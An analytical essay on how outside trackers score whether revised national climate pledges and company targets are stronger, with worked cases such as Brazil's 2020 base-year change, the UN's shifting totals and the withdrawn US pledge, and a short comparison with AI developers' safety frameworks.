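# How climate trackers judge whether new pledges are stronger, and whether their methods fit AI safety frameworks

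## What a revised pledge is and what it can be compared with

Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty adopted in December 2015. The treaty sets a shared temperature goal and lets each country decide its own part in reaching it. Each government states its part in a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a public pledge that it writes and renews every five years. Most NDCs set a limit on greenhouse gas emissions in some future year. Many large companies also publish climate targets. Since 2023, developers of advanced AI systems have published comparable documents, called safety frameworks, in which they state how they will test their models for severe risks and how they will respond to what they find.

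All of these are promises that their authors can rewrite. The author of a new version has good reason to present it as an improvement, and an outsider who wants to check has to decide what to compare it with. Climate trackers, the outside organisations that read and score climate pledges, have worked on that problem through several rounds of revised pledges, but nobody has settled it for AI.

### The pledge cycle

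The negotiators chose self-set pledges deliberately. The Kyoto Protocol, the earlier climate treaty, bound developed countries to cut emissions, while developing countries could take part by providing offsets. *Paris+10 diagnosis* (Torres Gunfaus, Deprez and Kauffmann, 2025) describes the Paris Agreement's design as an improved form of "pledge and review": each country decides how much to pledge, and shared reporting rules let others review the pledge and apply political pressure. All three authors work at IDDRI, a French think tank that supported the French presidency of the 2015 conference, so their account partly reflects what the designers hoped for.

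Under the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2015), each party "shall" prepare, communicate and maintain successive nationally determined contributions, or NDCs (Article 4.2), and communicate one every five years (Article 4.9). Each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the country's "then current" one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", with allowance for the country's responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances (Article 4.3).

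Progression requires only that a pledge move in the right direction, so a country can meet it by tightening its limit a token amount, even if it could do far more. Highest possible ambition concerns how far the country goes, but the treaty does not define it. In *The Legal Power of Highest Possible Ambition* (2025), Voigt, Sauter and colleagues, a team of climate lawyers and scientists, interpret it as a duty of due diligence, meaning that the government must do its utmost and each increase should match the best effort it can feasibly make. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in an advisory opinion of July 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), the judges held that the content of an NDC is not entirely up to the party, and that the exact standard depends on, among other things, how much the country has contributed to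 cumulative emissions. How strictly progression binds countries is a legal question, though a court in Mexico has suspended a revised pledge.

Article 4.11 covers changes between rounds. It lets a party change its current pledge whenever it likes "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", but does not expressly ban downward adjustments. Whether they are allowed was an open question, and *The Legality of Downgrading Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Rajamani and Brunnée, 2016) is about that question, prompted by the first American retreat from the treaty.

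In practice, parties follow the five-year schedule loosely. Voigt and colleagues report that only 24 of 195 parties met the deadline of 10 February 2025 for the latest round. By September, 57 had submitted pledges, according to a United Nations Environment Programme figure cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

### A new pledge and an edited one

People use "updated NDC" loosely for both a new pledge, such as a 2035 pledge that follows one for 2030, and a revision of an existing pledge, such as a 2030 pledge rewritten before 2030. A scorer has to treat the two differently.

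An edited pledge keeps its target year, so a scorer can compare the old and new emissions limits directly, but a new pledge has a different target year, and a lower limit may then mean very little. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes in 2025 and pledges 80 million for 2030, then 78 million for 2035. The later limit is lower, but the required cut falls from 4 million tonnes a year to 0.4 million. It makes more sense to compare yearly rates, as *NDC Design* (de Villafranca Casas, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) did for the United States. The first US pledge was for 2025 and the 2021 pledge was for 2030, and the study scored the second as stronger because it required considerably larger cuts each year. *NDC Design*, commissioned by the German Environment Agency, assessed 20 NDCs from the 2020–21 round and is the most explicit published account of how to do this kind of scoring by hand.

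Countries also have to explain less when they update a first pledge than when they submit a new one. At the 2018 climate conference in Katowice, governments agreed on a list of information to accompany each NDC: the reference point for the target, the period, the gases and sectors, and the assumptions and methods. The list is mandatory from a country's second NDC onward, but parties that only updated their first one by 2020 were "strongly encouraged" to follow it. A country could therefore change the number a scorer most needs to trace without supplying all of this information.

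Neither Article 4.3 nor Article 4.11 sets a unit for measuring pledges. The Katowice list includes an entry on fairness and ambition, but there each government explains for itself why its pledge is a progression. Governments also state their pledges in forms that are not directly comparable. Some promise a percentage cut below a past base year, and others a percentage cut below a business-as-usual baseline, which is a projection of emissions without the pledge. Others limit emissions intensity, the emissions per unit of economic output, which lets total emissions rise as the economy grows. Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025), in *The Paris Agreement Turns 10*, found wide disparities in baselines, target years and methods, and no binding benchmark for the expectation that ambition will rise. They add that by 2024, 111 of the 195 parties had submitted conditional pledges, which apply only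 if finance or other help arrives from abroad.

The court's opinion has not filled this gap, so scoring the pledges is still left to outsiders. The Oxford lawyer Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, argues that the judges made the duties firmer and more precise, but that oversight and review still rest on what each country determines for itself.

### Company targets and AI safety frameworks

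A company's climate target is hard to interpret unless it states which emissions it covers. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most companies use, scope 1 covers emissions from what the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product. For an oil company, scope 3 includes the burning of the fuel it sells, which accounts for most of its emissions. A company that narrows its target from all three scopes to scopes 1 and 2 can keep the same percentage cut while dropping most of the tonnes it had promised to cut.

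Companies usually set a near-term target, about five to ten years away, and a long-term one, typically net zero by 2050, when removals from the atmosphere must balance any remaining emissions. A board that keeps its 2050 target but weakens its 2030 target can truthfully announce that its net-zero goal is unchanged, although the extra emissions before 2050 stay in the atmosphere. No treaty dictates when companies must set or revise these targets.

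AI safety frameworks are newer than climate pledges. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve policies published by December 2025.

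Most AI safety frameworks follow if-then rules. The developer names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then runs evaluations, which are tests meant to show whether a model is near a threshold. If it is, the developer must apply safeguards, meaning tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and limits on what users can get the model to do. OpenAI's framework had two levels. A model at "High" needed safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

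Some frameworks also commit the developer to stopping in certain cases. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight.

A revision can change any of these parts. A developer can move a threshold, drop a test, make a required safeguard a recommended one, or add an exception to a halting rule. These changes are material because they alter what the commitment requires, but renumbering the levels does not. METR found provisions for updating in all twelve policies, so revision is built into them, as it is into the Paris cycle. The stated purpose of updating is to keep up with a developing understanding of AI risk. That means a revision could make a policy stronger or weaker, whereas Article 4.3 calls for each new pledge to go further than the last.

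### Four things to compare a pledge with

An invented middle-income country emits 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and is still growing. Its pledge allowed 140 million tonnes in 2035. The government now lowers that to 130 million and calls this progress. A scorer can check the claim against the previous pledge, an external benchmark (a standard from outside the pledge, here the country's fair share of a pathway that limits warming to 1.5°C), the current-policy projection (what the country will emit if it keeps its present policies and adds none), or the most the country could do.

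| Yardstick | Million tonnes in 2035 | Verdict on a pledge of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous pledge | 140 | Stronger, by 10 |
| External benchmark | 135 | Sufficient, with 5 to spare |
| Current-policy projection | 120 | Requires nothing new; 10 too loose |
| What the country could do | 100 | 30 short of its best |

Two scorers could publish opposite headlines about this pledge and both have their sums right.

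The comparison with the previous pledge is the progression test, and the most mechanical of the four. Even so, the two numbers rarely arrive in the same units. De Villafranca Casas and colleagues converted each target into tonnes in the target year, applied the same conversion factors for the different gases, left out land use and forests where they could, and scored the conditional and unconditional parts apart. They wanted a drop of more than 1% before they would call a target stronger. South Korea had moved from a cut below business as usual to an absolute limit, a firmer kind of target, but the limit worked out the same in tonnes, so they recorded no increase. Moldova's pledged cuts had grown slightly, but its methods had changed so much since the first NDC that they declined to judge. (Their detailed rating table has a wrinkle of its own: it defines a weaker target as one with less than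 1% difference, which on its face puts a 0.5% improvement in the same box as a loosening.)

This comparison favors governments that started with weak pledges. They can strengthen their pledges for years with little effort, while a government that began near its limit has no room to improve.

The comparison with the current-policy projection is meant to detect that. Kenya's updated pledge set a slightly lower limit than its previous one, and Kenya now committed to covering 21% of the costs itself, whereas the earlier pledge had depended entirely on international support. The new limit was still above the current-policy projection, and de Villafranca Casas and colleagues did not count it as an increase in mitigation ambition. They treated Russia the same way, because it could meet its slightly lower target without any additional policy. For a full pass, they combine two of the four comparisons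 and require the new limit to be lower than both the old limit and the projection, a test the invented country would fail.

It seems right that a scorer should not count a ceiling as ambitious if the country will stay under it anyway, because such a ceiling constrains no one. One fair objection to that rule is that a government that legislates before updating its pledge lowers its own projected emissions, which makes the pledge look as if it has no effect. The projection also depends on assumptions about economic growth, so it can change between rounds without any government action. Whether the ceiling moved up or down is worth recording separately.

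An external benchmark does not depend on the country's own numbers. The International Court of Justice has helped by naming 1.5°C as the parties' primary agreed temperature goal. Rajamani welcomes the result but doubts the reasoning, since the decisions that the judges relied on also reaffirmed the treaty's full range, from "well below 2°C" down to 1.5°C. According to Just Security's summary of the opinion, all NDCs taken together must make the 1.5°C limit achievable. The larger difficulty is that this collective requirement does not set a number for each country, so somebody has to divide the total. If the scorer asks every country to halve its emissions, the invented country's benchmark falls from 135 million tonnes to 50 million, and the same pledge goes from passing comfortably to failing badly. Bansard, who led the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reporting team, notes that the principle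 of differentiated responsibilities still has to be put into practical form before anyone can use it to assess NDCs.

The last comparison is with what the country could do. This is the test of highest possible ambition, and it is the hardest to put a figure on. Nobody can observe the 100 million tonnes in the last row of the table, so a modeller would have to estimate it or infer it from what similar countries have managed. Mayer (2024), in *The 'Highest Possible Ambition' on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard*, explores what it would mean to take the phrase seriously in law, and Voigt and colleagues offer legal and scientific indicators for it. Even without such an estimate, a pledge looser than the current-policy projection fails the test, provided the projection is sound, because the country is already on course to do better. The test can also conflict with progression, since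 a country whose economy has collapsed might offer everything it can and still fall short of its last pledge.

### The trackers

Four organisations do most of the comparing that matters here.

- The Climate Action Tracker, which the research groups Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute run together, judges whether each new national pledge is stronger than the last.
- Climate Watch, from the World Resources Institute, catalogues NDCs and sets their contents side by side.
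- The Science Based Targets initiative, which CDP, the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and WWF founded, writes standards for company targets and validates targets against them.
- METR compares the contents of AI safety frameworks and does not grade them.

De Villafranca Casas and colleagues reviewed five tools covering national pledges (NDCs) as they stood in January 2021, and only the Climate Action Tracker translated old and new targets into a common unit. WWF's checklist drew on the Climate Action Tracker to judge progression. The Climate Transparency partnership's tool recorded what each country reported, and Climate Watch and a German institute's NDC Explorer did not assess progression. The independent judgements of whether pledges had become stronger or weaker therefore all relied on the Climate Action Tracker team's calculations, which covered 40 parties in detail.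 The German study is not a fully independent check on those calculations either, because five of its eight authors worked at NewClimate Institute.

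## The Climate Action Tracker's verdicts on three rounds of national pledges

Most outside judgements of national pledges rely on calculations by one team, the Climate Action Tracker. The 40 governments it analyses (the European Union apparently counts as one) produce about 85% of world emissions, according to its *Mid-year check on 2035 climate plans* (2025). For each government, its analysts work out how many tonnes of emissions the pledge allows, compare that level with a benchmark, and publish a verdict on the change.

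### From a pledge to a number of tonnes

For some pledges, the scorer does little more than subtract the promised percentage from base-year emissions or, for a cut below business as usual, from the emissions that the government projects for the target year. The UN's climate secretariat used the same steps for its own totals (UNFCCC, 2022). The starting figure matters as much as the percentage. In 2020, Brazil kept the same percentage but loosened its limit by applying that percentage to a higher figure for base-year emissions.

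Intensity targets also need an economic forecast. In the Climate Action Tracker's *Estimating national emissions*, the analysts describe calculating the emissions per unit of output that the target implies and multiplying that by projected GDP in the target year. If a country promises to halve its intensity while its economy doubles, the allowed tonnes stay where they are. If forecasters then raise their growth estimate, the same promise allows more. (India's 2035 pledge has higher percentages than its last one and a looser limit.)

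The analysts also exclude forests and land use from the figures wherever they can, because governments can revise their estimates of how much carbon their forests absorb. The Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* (2025) gives examples. Australia reports a 28% fall in emissions since 2005, but almost all of it comes from revisions to the land figures, and emissions from fossil fuels and industry fell by only 2%. Russia doubled its estimate of how much carbon its forests absorb. With land use excluded, Brazil's 2035 target was very close to the range the analysts already expected under current policies.

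Some of these conversions depend on judgement. Switzerland has not made clear how much of its cut will come from carbon credits bought abroad, so the analysts assume that it will achieve 60–67% of the 2035 target at home. A different assumption would change the number of tonnes calculated for the pledge.

### Two yardsticks

The tracker compares the resulting level with two benchmarks. The first, a modelled domestic pathway, is a feasible, least-cost route for a country's emissions in a world that holds warming to 1.5°C, regardless of who pays for it. The second, a fair share, is the part of the global effort that the country ought to contribute, which for a rich country can be more than it could achieve within its own borders.

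From 2009 the Climate Action Tracker rated targets on fair share alone. It added domestic pathways in 2021 because, as its *Redefining climate action* explains, many fair-share calculations would let some countries keep emitting at high levels, and the remaining carbon budget had become too small for that. Some lawyers defend the fair-share approach. Ritz (2022), in *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States’ Mitigation Obligations*, judged the tracker's equity tool the best available way to divide the global total among states.

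Rich countries' targets tend to rate better against their domestic pathways than against their fair shares. The UK's and Norway's 2035 targets are in line with their domestic pathways, but the Climate Action Tracker holds that both countries would also have to pay for cuts abroad to meet their fair shares. The EU's target meets neither standard. It pledged a cut of 66.25–72.5% below 1990 levels by 2035, while its domestic pathway requires at least 77%. Excluding land use, Canada's target is 40–49% below 2005 levels, against a benchmark of 65%.

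Kenya's unconditional 2035 target, the part it promises to meet without foreign money, is compatible with 1.5°C when the analysts measure it against Kenya's fair share. But it also allows more emissions than they expect under Kenya's current policies. So the target is consistent with Kenya's fair share, yet requires nothing beyond what Kenya was already expected to do.

The Climate Action Tracker uses the two yardsticks to rate countries on a scale. In its *CAT rating methodology*, the classes correspond to the warming that would result if every country followed the rated country's approach. "Almost sufficient" means warming below 2°C, though not well below it. "Insufficient" means 2–3°C, "Highly insufficient" means 3–4°C, and "Critically insufficient" means more than 4°C. These ratings grade the level of a pledge, and the tracker has a separate page on whether that level has changed.

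### Stronger, or not stronger

That page is the Climate Action Tracker's *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker*, which also keeps the tallies from earlier rounds. In those rounds, the tracker classed each analysed country that submitted a new pledge as either "stronger NDC target" or "did not increase ambition". When a country it does not analyse submits a pledge, the tracker records the submission without a verdict.

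The "did not increase ambition" category covers pledges that are no stronger than before, pledges that are only marginally stronger, and pledges that look stronger on paper but would allow more emissions than current policies are already expected to produce. The tracker's definition does not quantify "marginal", whereas de Villafranca Casas and colleagues set the threshold at 1%.

The tracker has no category for weakened pledges. It counts governments that loosened their limits together with those that tightened them slightly, so the tally is a poor way to find backsliding. Readers have to check each country's page to learn how many countries weakened their pledges.

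By December 2021, 128 parties had submitted new targets. The tracker counted the EU once in this round, so the total is 127 countries plus the EU. It analysed 35 of the targets and found 23 stronger and 12 not. Between 2022 and the COP29 climate conference in November 2024, 69 countries submitted an update. The tracker analysed 42 of those and found 5 stronger and 37 not.

Part of the drop from 23 of 35 stronger pledges in 2021 to 5 of 42 in the middle round comes from a change in how the tracker counted the EU. It does not say how it counted the bloc in that round, but its figures imply that it counted each member state separately. The 69 countries that updated their pledges and the 126 that did not add up to 195, about the total when member states are listed singly. The stronger evidence is that the tracker covers 40 governments, so it could not have given 42 verdicts if the EU were a single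 entry. The 27 members cannot fit among the 5 stronger pledges, so they must be among the other 37. Counting the EU once leaves roughly 11 pledges that did not increase ambition, which makes the result 5 of 16. That is closer to a third than an eighth, but still much worse than 2021.

| Round | Verdicts as published | EU counted as | With the EU counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2021 | 23 stronger, 12 not | 1 | 23 of 35 stronger |
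| 2022 to November 2024 | 5 stronger, 37 not | 27 (inferred) | 5 of about 16 stronger |
| 2035 targets, to March 2026 | 2 compatible with 1.5°C, 53 others | 27 | 2 of about 29 compatible |

### A different question for 2035

The last row of the table uses a different measure from the two above it. For the 2035 round, the tracker replaced "stronger" as its headline measure with a count of pledges that are "1.5°C compatible" against their modelled domestic pathways. By late March 2026, 133 countries had submitted 2035 targets, and two were rated compatible. The page also lists 53 other submissions from analysed countries, including all 27 EU members, and 78 from countries it does not analyse. The two compatible pledges are not among the 53, since the three numbers add up to 133. About twenty more parties submitted pledges over the following five months, so the count of two may have changed.

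The tracker had reasons to switch. At COP28 in 2023, governments finished the first global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the treaty requires every five years, and called on each other for pledges aligned with 1.5°C. The old test had also become too easy to pass, since a country whose emissions are already falling will nearly always set a lower emissions target for a later year.

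A country qualifies for the new label if its 2030 and 2035 targets are both below the domestic pathway. It can also qualify if its 2030 target is only close to the pathway, provided its 2035 target is below it and the country could reasonably get from the first target to the second. For developing countries, the analysts use the conditional 2035 target, which depends on foreign support.

The United Arab Emirates could have been a success under the 2021 question but is a failure under the 2026 one. It kept its 2030 target at a 7% cut and pledged a 44% cut below 2019 levels by 2035. The Climate Action Tracker's *The climate is warming and sea levels rising* (2025) called the new target "significantly more ambitious" than the 2030 one but still did not give it the label, because the two targets together implied an unrealistic acceleration.

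The figures 23 of 35, 5 of 16 and 2 of 29 therefore don't form a trend. The share of pledges that improved did fall between the first figure and the second. The drop from the second to the third shows only that improving a pledge is easier than making it compatible with a 1.5°C pathway. In 2021, the tracker could call a pledge stronger even if it wasn't compatible with one. The benchmark also changed. According to the Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways*, the analysts have used new pathways, from a later set of climate scenarios, since September 2023, so a pledge could gain or lose compatibility without changing.

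A consistent series would require applying the old test to the 2035 pledges, and the Climate Action Tracker published enough commentary in November 2025 to make a start. China promised a cut of 7–10% from its peak, which its existing policies were already on course to meet. Russia pledged emissions 27–33% below 1990 levels when its current policies were heading for 30–35% below. Türkiye measured its target against a business-as-usual projection so high that the target required no further action. All three would fall into the old "did not increase ambition" category, even though China had moved from intensity targets to an absolute limit on all greenhouse gases, a change the analysts welcomed. New Zealand's target might even allow higher emissions than its 2030 one. Australia and Canada set targets far tighter than their policies would deliver, so they pass the half of the test that concerns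 policies. Overall, the third round would look mixed, and probably better than 2 in 29.

The tracker has also changed what it means by progression. Its November 2025 update measures progression partly by whether new targets "narrow the gap to a 1.5°C-aligned pathway". In Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement, progression means going beyond the previous pledge, and highest possible ambition is a separate requirement. The tracker estimates that world emissions under the pledges would be 53–57 billion tonnes in 2030 and 48–52 billion in 2035, a fall of 5 billion. Over the same five years, the 1.5°C pathway falls by 6 billion, from 27 billion to 21 billion. The tracker describes the wider gap as a weakening of ambition, even though pledged emissions fall.

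This reading can be defended, because pledges can get stronger while the gap to the goal widens. The widening is less certain than the summary suggests, though. The tracker puts the gap at 26–29 billion tonnes in 2030 and 26–31 billion in 2035, so only the upper end of the range grows. The reading also uses one word for both the direction of the pledge and the distance to the goal, so a government that did tighten its limit can fairly complain. Scoring separately whether the limit moved and how far it still is from the benchmark avoids this complaint. It also keeps the first score comparable from round to round when the benchmark is revised.

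### The UN's totals: 10%, 12% and 6%

Verdicts on individual countries do not show whether the pledges add up to more than before. The UN climate secretariat calculates the total, and between October 2025 and October 2026 it published three different figures for how far world emissions would fall by 2035 if governments kept their pledges.

| Announced | Parties with new pledges | Share of world emissions | World cut by 2035 | US pledge |
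|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 64 | 30% | about 10% | counted |
| 10 November 2025 | 113 | 69% | 12% | counted |
| 27 October 2026 | 154 | 71% | 6% | removed |

UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) states that the 64 pledges it covers do not support wide-ranging global conclusions. It found that the new pledges show "progression" in quality, credibility and the share of the economy they cover. The emissions of the 64 parties would fall 17% below 2019 levels, according to *World enters 'new era' of climate action* (Lennon, 2025), published by the UN's news service. The 10% is a world figure from a separate calculation, in which the secretariat added targets that governments had submitted or merely announced by the report's publication date, according to the organisers of that year's climate conference, COP30 (2025). Simon Stiell, who heads the secretariat, gave the result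 as around 10%.

Thirteen days later, the UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025), an update sent to governments as a letter, raised this to 12%. China and the EU had formally submitted their targets in the meantime. Both had already announced their numbers in September, so the extra two percentage points probably reflect firmer data more than new ambition. For parties with no 2035 target, the secretariat assumed either constant emissions or a gradual move towards their long-term goal, and reported that the choice made little difference.

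The 12% includes land use and has an uncertainty range of 7–18%. Without land use, the figure in the same letter is 7%, with a range of 1–13%.

The next figure for the promised cut was 6%. *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, compares it with the 10% of a year before. It is half the secretariat's last figure for 2025. World emissions in 2019 were about 55.6 billion tonnes on the November 2025 numbers, so six percentage points are a little over 3 billion tonnes a year.

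The news agency gives two reasons for the drop, that the US is no longer counted in the total and that real pledges have replaced modelled ones, but doesn't quantify either. When the US abandoned its net-zero goal, the tracker cut its estimate of the share of world emissions covered by such goals from 89% to 77%, which implies that the US emits about 12% of the total. The six-point drop therefore equals about half of US emissions. The withdrawn US pledge was to cut emissions to 61–66% below 2005 levels by 2035. If the secretariat now projects that US emissions will fall only slowly without that pledge, the withdrawal alone could account for most of the drop.

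Coverage of world emissions rose only from 69% to 71%, but the countries included changed substantially. Without the US, which the later figure excludes, the November 2025 total is about 57%, so parties that submitted pledges afterwards must account for about 14 points. The secretariat had previously used its own assumptions for those countries. If their actual pledges were looser than it had assumed, the projected total for world emissions rose even though no government weakened its pledge.

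Differences in what the figures include could also explain part of the drop. The 12% was a central estimate that included both conditional and unconditional pledges. The 6% rises to 9% when conditional elements are included, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026), which carried the Press Trust of India's account. If the 6% leaves out the conditional parts, the nearest equivalent of last year's 12% is between 6% and 9%. Neither news story states whether the 6% includes land use. If it does not, the right comparison is with 7%, and most of the drop disappears.

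The remaining possibility is that governments weakened their pledges. The best evidence comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which compared yearly rates of reduction to avoid the problem of different target years. IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) found that the 2035 pledges require no faster cuts than the 2030 pledges did. The agency treated the American commitments as abandoned, so the US pledge does not inflate its totals. An unchanged pace shows a lack of ambition, but it is not a weakening and cannot explain a total that halved in a year.

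*The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), by PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, looked at the level of the pledges instead. It found that only five new pledges fit any of the 1.5°C allocations it tested, though almost all fit at least one allocation for staying below 2°C. The tracker passed only two, but it also required the right 2030 target, whereas PBL passed a pledge if it met any one of several allocations.

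The fall from 12% to 6% therefore seems to come mostly from a change in which countries' pledges the secretariat adds up. To show whether pledges got weaker, an analysis should compare totals for the same countries on both dates and report the effect of countries joining or leaving separately.

### A pledge that its government had abandoned

The US submitted its 2035 pledge in December 2024, under President Biden. In January 2025 the Trump administration began to withdraw from the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. During that year, the registry held a formally valid pledge that the government did not intend to meet.

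The scorers treated the US pledge differently. The UN secretariat still counted it in October 2025, and *UN says updated NDCs show progression* (Hindustan Times, 2025) reported objections from experts who thought the commitments unlikely to be fulfilled. The UN's choice is defensible, since a secretariat that serves governments can hardly decide which of their submissions are sincere. The Climate Action Tracker discounted the pledge, but only in part of its analysis. Its November 2025 update lists the US among the countries that had submitted a 2035 target and includes it in the 74% of world emissions that those targets cover. The update treats the pledge as void in the scenario for official pledges but restores it in the optimistic scenario, where a footnote estimates that the American targets shift projected warming by 0.06–0.07°C.

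Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but the update tracker's verdict classes don't cover withdrawn pledges. Every country is classed as either having submitted a pledge or not. Yet a withdrawn pledge requires less than any pledge could, so it ought to be the clearest case of backsliding in the round.

The most sensible replacement for a withdrawn pledge is the current-policy projection, because only policies still hold emissions down. The tracker's projection for the US had also weakened, from emissions 29–39% below 2005 levels in 2030 under Biden's policies to 19–30% below under Trump's. A scorer should record the lost pledge and the weaker policies separately, because the next administration could restore the pledge by rejoining, while the weaker policies are already showing up in emissions. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any major economy,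 according to Yeni Şafak's *World on track for 2.6C warming as climate action falls short* (2026), an article on a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report.

### Pledges in degrees

Every November the tracker uses national emissions levels to estimate warming by 2100 under four scenarios. For countries it does not analyse, it either uses another group's conversion of the pledge or assumes business as usual, according to its *Global emissions and temperature*. The 2024 column below comes from its *As the climate crisis worsens, the warming outlook stagnates* (2024). The latest figures come from a briefing of 12 November 2026, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026).

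| Scenario | Nov 2024 | Nov 2025 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |
| 2030 and 2035 targets (2030 only in 2024) | 2.6°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Those targets plus binding long-term ones | 2.1°C | 2.2°C | 2.1°C |
| Everything announced, fully delivered | 1.9°C | 1.9°C | 1.9°C |

After two years and a whole round of new pledges, every figure is back where it started.

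The dip to 2.6°C in 2025 shows how rounding can exaggerate a small change. Before rounding, the estimate fell from 2.69°C to 2.64°C, a twentieth of a degree (the tracker's text has "half a degree", evidently a slip). The Climate Action Tracker explained in its summary that most of the fall came from a change in its method, the extension of China's emissions pathway to 2100, and that new policy contributed little. Readers who see only a headline of "2.7 down to 2.6" would miss that explanation. The return to 2.7°C may be just as small, although Europa Press' *Las políticas actuales encaminan al mundo a un calentamiento de 2,7 °C* (2026) quotes the tracker's lead author, Sarah Heck, as saying that climate action is going backwards in the US, Canada and New Zealand.

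Another reason not to judge pledges by these temperatures is that the analysts replace any target looser than the current-policy projection with the projection itself. This follows the same principle as the "did not increase ambition" rule and keeps empty pledges from distorting the total. It also means that a government can loosen such a target further without changing the world estimate.

UNEP makes its own estimate each autumn. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2026: The Point of Return* projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 even if governments fully implement their current pledges, as Yeni Şafak reported. That matches the tracker's scenario for 2030 and 2035 targets. The previous year's report had a headline figure of 2.8°C (Anderson, 2025, *World on Track for 2.8°C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*). The difference between the two figures doesn't show whether anything improved,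 because the 2.8°C figure assumes current policies and the 2.6°C figure assumes governments fully implement their pledges.

The UN synthesis of October 2026 gives a lower range again, 1.7–2.3°C, because it assumes that countries also meet their long-term targets, most of which promise net zero emissions around 2050. By the tracker's figures, those targets lower projected warming by half a degree, from 2.6°C to 2.1°C, more than any revision of a 2030 or 2035 pledge has done since 2024. They are also the least well supported of the pledges. By October 2025 the tracker had assessed the net-zero targets of 41 countries and found the design of six acceptable. Those six cover 8% of world emissions.

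## Brazil 2020: the same percentage from a larger base year

President Dilma Rousseff presented Brazil's first pledge under the Paris Agreement at the UN in September 2015. Brazil promised to cut its emissions 37% below 2005 levels by 2025, and gave 43% by 2030 as an indicative further cut. An annex put 2005 emissions, including those from clearing forests, at 2.1 billion tonnes, and the targets at about 1.3 billion tonnes for 2025 and 1.2 billion for 2030. UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2015* (2015) gives the same figures.

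On 9 December 2020 Jair Bolsonaro's government submitted an update. It kept the percentages at 37 and 43 and made the 2030 cut a firm commitment, but it no longer stated the limits in tonnes. It referred readers to Brazil's Third National Communication, a report sent to the UN in April 2016, for the size of the 2005 emissions. That report put them at 2.84 billion tonnes, usually rounded to 2.8. Many observers thought at first that Brazil had simply reconfirmed its pledge, according to Rainforest Foundation Norway's *Brazil increases emission allowance in new climate plan*.

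### What the larger base allows

A cut of 43% leaves 57% of the base, so the limits for 2030 are:

- 2015 pledge: 2.10 × 0.57 = 1.20 billion tonnes
- 2020 pledge: 2.84 × 0.57 = 1.62 billion tonnes

The limit rose by about 0.4 billion tonnes. To hold it at 1.2 billion, Brazil would have needed to cut emissions by 58% from the base year (1 − 1.2/2.84). *NDC and the carbon trick maneuver* (2020), published a day after the update by Observatório do Clima, a network of Brazilian environmental groups, gives 57% because it rounds the base to 2.8.

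The 2025 limit rose slightly more, by 0.46 billion tonnes on the network's figures. The network treated this as the clearer breach of the treaty, because in 2015 Brazil had firmly pledged the 2025 cut and only indicated the 2030 one. Most coverage used the 2030 number.

A limit of 1.6 billion tonnes required very little of Brazil, which could meet it while still clearing forest at the 2019 rate. The network estimated the country's 2019 emissions at 1.57 billion tonnes. The Amazon lost 10,129 square kilometres of forest that year, while Brazil's own climate policy had set a goal of 3,925.

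The Climate Action Tracker's *Climate Target Update Tracker* put Brazil's pledge in its "did not increase ambition" class, but the text of the entry described it as backsliding. The new limits were also well above the tracker's projection of emissions under current policies. The analysts noted that the 2030 cut was now a commitment but gave Brazil no credit for that change, just as de Villafranca Casas and colleagues gave South Korea none for its firmer kind of target.

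### Why the new inventory was not the problem

Brazil's third inventory (the government's official account of its emissions) raised the 2005 figure mainly because it used a better method for land use. There is good reason to think this was a genuine correction. UNEP had already noted in 2015 that modelling groups put Brazil's past emissions higher than the official figure. Observatório do Clima, which accused the government of an accounting trick, still called the change of method normal and said that targets should always use the latest inventory. Política por Inteiro (2023), a Brazilian policy monitor, later defended using the fourth inventory on the same grounds.

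When Brazil made its promise in 2015, the percentage and the tonnes meant the same limit. The third inventory, published in April 2016, raised the base-year estimate, so the same percentage now allowed more emissions than the tonnes did. The government had to pick one, and it kept the percentage and stopped publishing the tonnes. It had a defence, because its formal promise was the percentage and it had added the tonnes "for clarification purposes only". On this reading, Brazil kept its promise, and the limit had already loosened when the inventory came out. But as the tracker's analysts pointed out, estimates of the past had changed while the situation for the future had not.

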